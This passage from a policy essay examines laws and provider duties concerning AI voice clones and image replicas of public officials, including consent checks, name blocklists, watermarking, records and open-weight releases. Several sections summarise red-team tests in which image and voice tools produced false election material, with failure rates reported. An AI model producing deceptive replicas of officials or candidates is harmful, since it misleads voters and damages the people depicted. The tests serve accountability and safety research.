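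EU lawmakers acted before the outcome was known. The 2026 amendments also ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and companies had until 2 December to comply. Matheson explains that the ban covers systems built for that purpose and systems whose providers have not put adequate safeguards in place. The second part matters more for a general image generator, because its provider cannot escape the ban by saying that customers misused the system.

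xAI has also fought an American version of such a ban. Minnesota prohibits technology for "nudifying" pictures of people, and a federal judge refused to block the law at xAI's request. He found "without hesitation" that the balance of harms heavily favoured the state (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*).

### Labels and voice tools in India

India's February 2026 amendment to the IT Rules covers audio and visual material that a computer has made or altered so that it could pass for a real person or event. An online service that lets users create such material must label it prominently, and an audio clip must begin with a spoken notice. The service must also embed permanent metadata where technically feasible, including a unique identifier for the tool. It must not let users remove the label or the metadata.

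The government proposed in October 2025 that labels cover at least a tenth of the picture, but dropped that figure from the final rules. Routine editing such as noise reduction is exempt, and so is translation that doesn't change the substance of a recording. Calls like Eric Adams's would probably still need a label, because every word in them was newly generated.

The rules also require the service to take reasonable technical measures against unlawful synthetic material, including clips that misrepresent a person's identity, voice or statements in a way likely to deceive. A general voice cloner would therefore have to try to stop users from faking a minister's confession, which the NO FAKES Act would not require.

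A service that ignores these duties can lose its safe harbour, which is a serious threat to a social network with a built-in image generator. The threat may be weaker for a company that only runs a voice cloner, because the safe harbour protects services that handle other people's material, and it is debatable whether a clip generated by the company's own model counts.

Judges in Bombay have gone further where the person had not consented. In July 2024 Justice R.I. Chagla granted the singer Arijit Singh an interim order against Codible Ventures, whose service let people convert recordings into his voice, and against others who were using his name and image. In September 2025 Justice Arif Doctor granted the singer Asha Bhosle a similar order against Mayk, an American company that offered an AI version of her voice.

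Both judges reasoned that supplying a tool that can turn any voice into a celebrity's, without the celebrity's permission, violates personality rights. The defendants were offering the singers' voices by name, so the orders were justified in these cases. But a general voice cloner can also turn any voice into a celebrity's if a customer supplies a recording of the celebrity. Taken literally, the reasoning would make ElevenLabs' ordinary product unlawful in India unless every celebrity agreed to it. The orders were interim and neither case involved a general cloner, so another court may well limit the principle to tools that offer a particular person's voice.

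### Consent and marking

One kind of duty applies to far more products than the other. The table compares them using the two examples from the NO FAKES Act, with a politician in place of the senator.

| Rule | General voice cloner | Voice model sold under a politician's name |
|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act (not in force) | Lawful | Unlawful without authorisation |
| ELVIS Act | Probably lawful | Unlawful if the seller knows of no authorisation |
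| Bombay High Court orders | Unlawful if taken literally | Probably unlawful |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Must mark every output | Must mark every output |
| Indian IT Rules | Must label realistic output and try to block deceptive clips | The same |

Consent rules mostly apply to tools aimed at replicating a particular person, and few commercial providers need to offer one. A fraudster who cannot buy a ready-made replica of Mark Carney can upload one of his speeches to a general cloning tool. The rules are still worth having against sellers who use an official's name to sell replicas, but they do little to restrict general tools, which are the main way to make a replica.

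Marking rules apply to every customer's output, including a replica the official has approved. The United States has no federal rule of this kind for replicas. In 2024, California passed one that covers images, video and audio from AI systems with more than a million monthly users, and it later postponed the start to August 2026.

But a mark does not stop anyone from making or sending a fake. If the impostor who posed as Marco Rubio had used a provider that complied with Article 50, the voicemails would have carried a watermark that the foreign ministers could not hear. Of the legislation in the table, only India's would have required a company like ElevenLabs to try to stop the fake Biden call.

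## Which duties should model providers carry?

India's rules require a company like ElevenLabs to take reasonable measures against deceptive clips, but let the company choose them. Providers' main options are to confirm that a speaker consents before cloning a voice, refuse to replicate named officials, mark what their tools produce, keep records that link a clip to an account, act on officials' complaints, and run checks before releasing a model that anyone can download.

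A useful test is that a duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm with the least loss of lawful speech. The test adapts an idea from accident law. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should usually make whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply pay for it. With replicas, the main loss to limit is that of jokes, criticism and reporting.

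### Who wants what

Performers' unions want consent to be obtained before a replica is made. When OpenAI launched its video app Sora 2 in the autumn of 2025, the actor Bryan Cranston alerted the union SAG-AFTRA to possible abuses. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's executive director, called it a moment of "real concern and danger" for everyone in entertainment and for Americans generally, according to Michigan Public. Actors license their faces and voices for a living, so an unauthorised replica can take work from them. This is the union's best argument, but it barely applies to officials, since a senator loses no income when a comedian imitates her.

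Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation would rather hold the publisher of a harmful replica responsible than the toolmaker. A toolmaker that fears lawsuits will block lawful uses along with unlawful ones, because it cannot easily tell them apart.

Providers mostly want to write their own rules. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that OpenAI tried to "maximize creative freedom while preventing real harm". American lawmakers have mostly asked providers to do more voluntarily. According to Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Senator Mark Warner wrote to technology companies in March 2026 recommending measures against deceptive election material. The FTC proposed a firmer rule in February 2024 that would make a provider liable if it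 knew, or had reason to know, that customers were using its product to impersonate people and harm consumers.

### Confirming that the speaker consents

In the strict version of the consent check for voice cloning, the site shows a sentence, the speaker reads it aloud, and software checks the words and compares the voice with the recording the customer wants to clone. In the loose version, the customer ticks a box promising to have the right to use the voice.

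Microsoft and Google have required a recorded statement from the speaker in the voice-cloning services they sell to businesses. In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, a tool that could clone a voice from 15 seconds of audio. It decided not to release the tool widely, and also argued that any broad release of such technology should include a check that the speaker was knowingly taking part.

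In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American non-profit organisation that tests products, tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio using six voice-cloning products. It concluded in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of them failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. IT Brew (2025) identified the four as ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which asked only for a ticked box or a similar promise. According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), they had no technical means of ensuring that the speaker had agreed. Two voice actors are suing Lovo over clones of their own voices. Descript made the investigators record a consent statement, and Resemble AI also did more than those four, but neither product's safeguards were foolproof.

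This small test looked only at whether a check existed, so it does not show how often strict checks fail. It is also more than 18 months old, and the companies may have tightened their rules since. But requiring users to tick a box would not have stopped the people who cloned Marco Rubio's voice.

A strict check that requires the speaker to read a sentence aloud would also block lawful speech. Christopher Kohls could not have used a commercial cloner for his labelled parody of Kamala Harris, because Harris would not have read the sentence. Historians could not clone the voices of dead presidents. Jennifer Wexton could not have passed the check either, because she could no longer speak in the voice she wanted back. Providers therefore need staff who can approve such cases, as ElevenLabs did when it worked with Wexton's office.

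The consent check limits satire less than it might seem, because comedians can still imitate a voice themselves or hire someone who can, as they did until a few years ago. Most other lawful customers want to clone their own voice or that of someone they have hired, and the check takes them about a minute. Nobody later in the chain can prevent a fraudulent clone as easily, because a telephone company would have to listen to calls and a platform never sees a private voicemail. The provider should carry this duty because that arrangement burdens lawful speech least.

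American judges might not accept a law requiring the check, since the check would stop parody along with fraud. Congress could instead make it a condition of the safe harbour that the NO FAKES Act would give to general tools. A company that preferred to serve satirists could then skip the check and accept the risk of lawsuits.

### Refusing to replicate named officials

A provider can keep a list of people its tools will not imitate. An image service can check requests for listed names and uploaded photographs for matching faces, while a voice service can compare each new recording with the voices on its list. OpenAI recommended such a "no-go voice list" alongside a check that the speaker has consented, and ElevenLabs introduced one in early 2024 for candidates in American and British elections.

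In January 2024, OpenAI announced that its image generator DALL·E would decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. Kayser-Bril, in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, reported for the research group AlgorithmWatch that, before that year's EU elections, two of the largest providers were not following the safeguards they had announced. Refusing requests for named people could work well, though. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) asked four image generators for misleading election pictures, the tools produced them in 41% of runs. But according to Global News, ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked every request for a picture of a candidate, and failed only on requests about voters and ballots.

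Voice tools did much worse when the Center tested them two months later. It tried to make six popular products produce false election statements in the voices of politicians including Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. The tools produced them in 193 of 240 runs, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Leading AI voice-cloning tools ‘easily manipulated’ to produce convincing election disinformation* (2024). Only ElevenLabs blocked American and British politicians, and it still allowed some other European ones. The main weakness of a list of blocked politicians is that somebody has to decide who belongs on it, and while companies will include prime ministers, few will think of a county treasurer.

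### OpenAI's change of mind

OpenAI ended its blanket refusal to depict public figures on 25 March 2025, when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT that could produce "photorealistic output" (*Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, 2025). The generator would depict adult public figures unless they opted out through a form. Jang acknowledged that public figures are tricky when news, satire and the interests of the person shown overlap, and argued that employees of AI laboratories should not decide what people may create.

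That is a fair objection to a list, but OpenAI's staff still have to make judgments under the new policy. They used to decide who was too important to depict, and now they decide which pictures of a vice president are harmful. That decision is harder, but it leaves far more room for lawful speech. By filling in the opt-out form, a governor can also stop ChatGPT's users from making even obviously satirical pictures of her, a choice the law in most places does not give officials.

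CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that the Tow Center at Columbia University asked six image and video generators that October to show each of fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other well-known people at a protest. Grok produced all fifteen. Meta's tool refused only the singer Taylor Swift. ChatGPT produced about half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York. Google's Gemini had just begun to depict people it had previously refused. These results show how permissive the tools were, but a permitted image, such as one of Vance at a protest, may harm nobody.

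OpenAI's own tests come closer to measuring harm. Its system checks each request before generating anything, then checks uploaded pictures and the finished image. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (April 2026), testers sent ChatGPT Images 2.0 requests meant to break its rules. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 images broke them, and the checks missed 27 of those, or 3.9%. In a slower mode that reasons before drawing, a much smaller share of images broke the rules (464 of 6,944), but the checks missed 58 of those, or 12.5%. In both modes, fewer than 1% of all images were violations that got through, so the slower mode was not more dangerous overall.

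The September update broke the results down by subject. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 0.35% and 0.71% of adversarial "political" requests ended in a forbidden image for two versions of the new model, against 1.06% for the old one. These percentages match a set of 282 requests, which would mean that the models let through one, two and three images. OpenAI says none of the differences in this measure was statistically significant, and the numbers are too small to show any improvement.

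In October, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported in *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that OpenAI's new generator produced images spreading false claims about midterm candidates 80% of the time. DALL·E had complied with two of 20 requests based on false news stories when NewsGuard tested it in 2024.

OpenAI's and NewsGuard's figures could both be accurate, because OpenAI counted images that its automated grader judged to break its policy, while NewsGuard counted images that conveyed a falsehood about a candidate. The gap suggests that the policy allows, or the grader misses, many fakes that a candidate would call deceptive. Outsiders can therefore learn little from a provider's own failure rate unless they can see the requests and judge the images themselves.

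The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, found that ChatGPT had improved by October. In the Center's spring test, every tool produced convincing false election material, such as a fake government memo about ineligible voters. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that when the Center repeated its requests in October, ChatGPT consistently answered those about election fraud with cartoons. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, found real improvement at only one of the six companies they retested. Two others had made convincing fakes easier to produce. Google's Gemini had dropped its visible watermark, and Meta AI made a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April.

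OpenAI's safeguards seem to have become stricter for ballots and looser for candidates. In 2024, ChatGPT refused to make pictures of candidates but made misleading pictures of ballots. By October 2026, it was drawing cartoons about ballots and, if NewsGuard is right, making realistic fakes of candidates.

| Test | What the testers requested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, March 2024 | Misleading election images from four tools | 41% of runs failed; Midjourney was worst, at 65% |
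| Center for Countering Digital Hate, May 2024 | False statements in politicians' voices from six tools | 80% of runs failed |
| NewsGuard, 2024 | Images supporting false news stories | Grok failed in 16 of 20, Midjourney in 9, DALL·E in 2 |
| CJR, October 2025 | Fifteen public figures at a protest, from six tools | From none without permission (Sora) to all (Grok) |
| Ahmed, spring 2026 | Fake election material | Every tool produced some |
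| NewsGuard, October 2026 | False images of midterm candidates, from OpenAI's tool | 80% failed |

The table shows that companies with similar technology made very different choices. It cannot show whether the industry as a whole has improved, because each test used different requests.

Cartoons are the most promising safeguard in these tests. A cartoon of a minister taking a bribe still conveys the accusation, but nobody will mistake it for a photograph. Allowing only cartoons restricts satirists much less than refusing their requests, although a joke like Kohls's depends partly on sounding real. The principle therefore favours a duty to avoid realistic, deceptive depictions of officials over a duty to refuse officials by name. An exact list of names still makes sense for sexual images and for endorsements of investments, where officials have the same claim to protection as anyone else.

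Voices are harder to handle than images, because a cloned voice has no obvious equivalent of a cartoon. A provider could add a spoken notice or make the voice sound mechanical, but either would spoil some jokes. This is another reason to rely on the consent check for voices.

### Marking output

By September 2026 OpenAI was marking its images with metadata in a common standard, C2PA, and with SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. Sharing a watermark should make checking easier, because one detector could recognise images from both companies.

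The weak point is verification. When the Brennan Center's researchers gave the fakes back to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic, most of the chatbots got it wrong, even about images they had generated themselves. They still failed when the researchers repeated the test after California's marking law took effect. These tests do not show that the watermarks failed, since a chatbot may not consult the detector. But many people will ask a chatbot, and a wrong answer from the company whose model made the image could be worse than no answer.

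Google's change shows the same problem. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) notes that Gemini's images still carried an invisible watermark in October, after the visible one had gone. A journalist with the right software could still detect it, but an ordinary voter viewing an image on a phone lost the only sign that it was artificial.

Model providers should have a duty to mark AI output, as the AI Act already requires. A hidden mark costs them little and blocks almost no lawful speech, provided that it identifies the tool and not the customer. Platforms should have a duty to read the mark and show viewers a label, because only they can do both. Meta says that it uses C2PA and other industry signals to label AI material it detects, but nobody does the same for telephone calls.

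If viewers learn to expect a label on anything artificial, they may also trust unlabelled fakes more, including those made with tools that add no mark. Providers therefore have reason to avoid overselling marking, but not to abandon it.

### Keeping records

A provider that records which account made each clip can help investigators find the maker. It does not have to keep the clip, because a fingerprint and the time of creation would usually be enough. When a victim submits a suspicious recording, the provider compares it with the stored fingerprints or looks for its own watermark, and then looks up the account.

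According to Claburn, Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account when Consumer Reports tested them. Consumer Reports told a Senate subcommittee in 2025 that many of the services did not take basic precautions, such as collecting identifying information on customers who make deepfakes. Asking for a name without checking it does little to stop fraudsters, because they can invent one.

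Records have proved useful when a company looks for patterns. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to create seven fake journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories. The material was text, so the case is only indirect evidence about replicas, but OpenAI probably could not have connected the stories without account information.

Keeping records of users does not block speech directly, but it puts anonymous critics at risk, and officials such as Pawan Kalyan are the people most likely to ask a court for the names. A provider's records would expose more than a platform's do because they would also include unpublished drafts. A satirist in a country where mocking the president leads to prison would be right to avoid any service that kept such records.

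Most of the harm from a record-keeping duty comes from disclosure, so the duty should strictly limit it. Before a provider discloses who made a clip, a judge should find that the clip is probably unlawful, which is a higher bar than the NO FAKES Act sets for its subpoena. The provider should delete the records after a fixed time, perhaps a year. With those limits, the provider is the right party to keep records of realistic voice clones, since nobody else knows who typed the words. The case for keeping records is much weaker for cartoons and obviously fantastical images, which rarely deceive anyone.

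Fraudsters would still pay with stolen cards. But a payment record gives the police more to work with than they had in Judy Skene's case.

### Acting on complaints from officials

OpenAI learned how hard complaints can be to handle when users of Sora 2 made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. Sora had a strict rule for living people. Users could record a "cameo", a likeness of themselves that others could use, and the Tow Center found that the app made a video of a person only if the request tagged that person's cameo. This was close to the consent rule that SAG-AFTRA wanted, and Michigan Public reported that the union was grateful for OpenAI's promise to let people decide whether others could simulate them. The rule had gaps, since the detection company Reality Defender made deepfakes on Sora within a day of its release.

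Users freely made videos of dead people, who could not record cameos. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025) mentions Martin Luther King Jr., the actor Robin Williams and the physicist Stephen Hawking, and says that some of the videos showed them making racist statements. King's daughter Bernice objected. On 16 October 2025, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company was pausing depictions of him while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures.

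The announcement included a general rule that well-known people and their relatives "should ultimately have control over how their likeness is used", according to Fortune (2025), although OpenAI accepted that people have free-speech interests in depicting historical figures. An authorised representative could ask OpenAI to stop using a likeness. King never held public office, but the rule would let a dead president's children refuse a harsh but accurate dramatisation of a war he started. OpenAI had reasoned almost the opposite way about images in March.

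OpenAI had good reason to act on the racist videos that the estate complained about, but its remedy was much broader than the problem required. It could have refused demeaning fabrications of anyone without giving families control over other videos.

OpenAI has since stopped offering video generation. It closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the last day for developers' access, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Field (2026) reported in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* that the company also dropped plans to put video generation into ChatGPT. Civil-society critics objected that the closure gave no redress to people whom Sora videos had already harmed. They have a point, because the clips did not disappear with the app, and the cameo rule no longer protects anyone. Since the 2025 change, public figures who object to still images of themselves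 have had to opt out. Under OpenAI's latest *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, people who break the rules may lose access to its systems.

Unlike a platform, a provider that receives a complaint can stop the customer who made a clip from making more, and can confirm that a disputed recording came from its tool. That confirmation would help an official convince journalists that a confession is fake. If several large providers checked their records and found nothing, that would also help expose an official who falsely disowns a genuine recording, although it would not prove the recording genuine.

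Platforms are still responsible for removing copies already in circulation. So a provider should have to act only on the particular clip, not ban the official's face from its service. It should also tell the customer about the complaint and let them answer it. Otherwise a minister could suppress a joke while it is being drafted, without any judge or journalist noticing. Handling complaints this way takes staff time, which is harder for a small company to spare than a large one.

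### Checks before releasing an open-weight model

All five duties depend on the provider running the tool. Anyone can download and change the files of an open-weight model, so its developer gives up that control once the model is released. The developer never sees users' requests, so it cannot refuse them, and it has no customers to look up. The audits of ChatGPT, Gemini and the voice cloners do not cover open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

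Before publishing a model, a developer can test how convincingly it imitates well-known officials, remove their recordings from the training data, leave out the component that copies new voices, or build in a watermark. It can also decide not to publish, as Meta did in 2023 when it described a speech model called Voicebox but withheld it because of the risk of misuse. Microsoft published a speech model called VibeVoice in August 2025 with an audible disclaimer and a hidden watermark built in. Within weeks it found that people were using the model in ways it had not intended and disabled the code, but others had already copied the files.

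Each of these measures has drawbacks, and some do very little. Removing officials' recordings from the training data is unlikely to help much with a voice cloner, because the user supplies the recording. Leaving out the cloning component works, but it also prevents people with failing voices from keeping a private copy of their voice at home. Refusing to publish the model denies it to researchers, small studios and speakers of languages that commercial services ignore. It also denies it to people who use local tools because they do not trust a company with their drafts, including satirists who fear a hostile government.

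The principle does not clearly settle whether developers should carry a duty. Only the developer can prevent misuse at the source, which is a reason to place a duty on the developer. But the only reliable way to prevent misuse there is to withhold the model, and that would restrict more lawful speech than any of the other duties. Platforms, telephone companies and banks can each prevent some of the harm while restricting less speech, but none of them can prevent most of it.

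The benefit of withholding a model also depends on what others have published. If several comparable voice cloners are already available, withholding another does little to protect officials and deprives lawful users of a better tool. But withholding the first model that can copy a voice from a few seconds of telephone audio might give officials a year or two to change how they authenticate their calls. The length of that delay depends on competitors in other countries, so a developer can only guess at it.

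Finally, the principle compares parties but does not establish how much speech may be restricted to prevent a given amount of fraud. This gap hardly matters for hosted tools, because the consent check and the hidden watermark impose little burden. It matters a great deal for open-weight models, since people who agree on every fact about Judy Skene's losses could still disagree about whether her case justifies withholding voice models from the public.

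Some smaller duties do not depend on resolving this disagreement. Developers can avoid shipping ready-made voices of real officials, publish their test results, and turn on watermarking by default, although users can remove it. Sites that host models can take down those built to imitate a particular minister without permission, except those plainly meant as satire. Hugging Face already had a consent rule of this kind and did not enforce it, so legally requiring hosts to act on notices would probably achieve more than another written policy.
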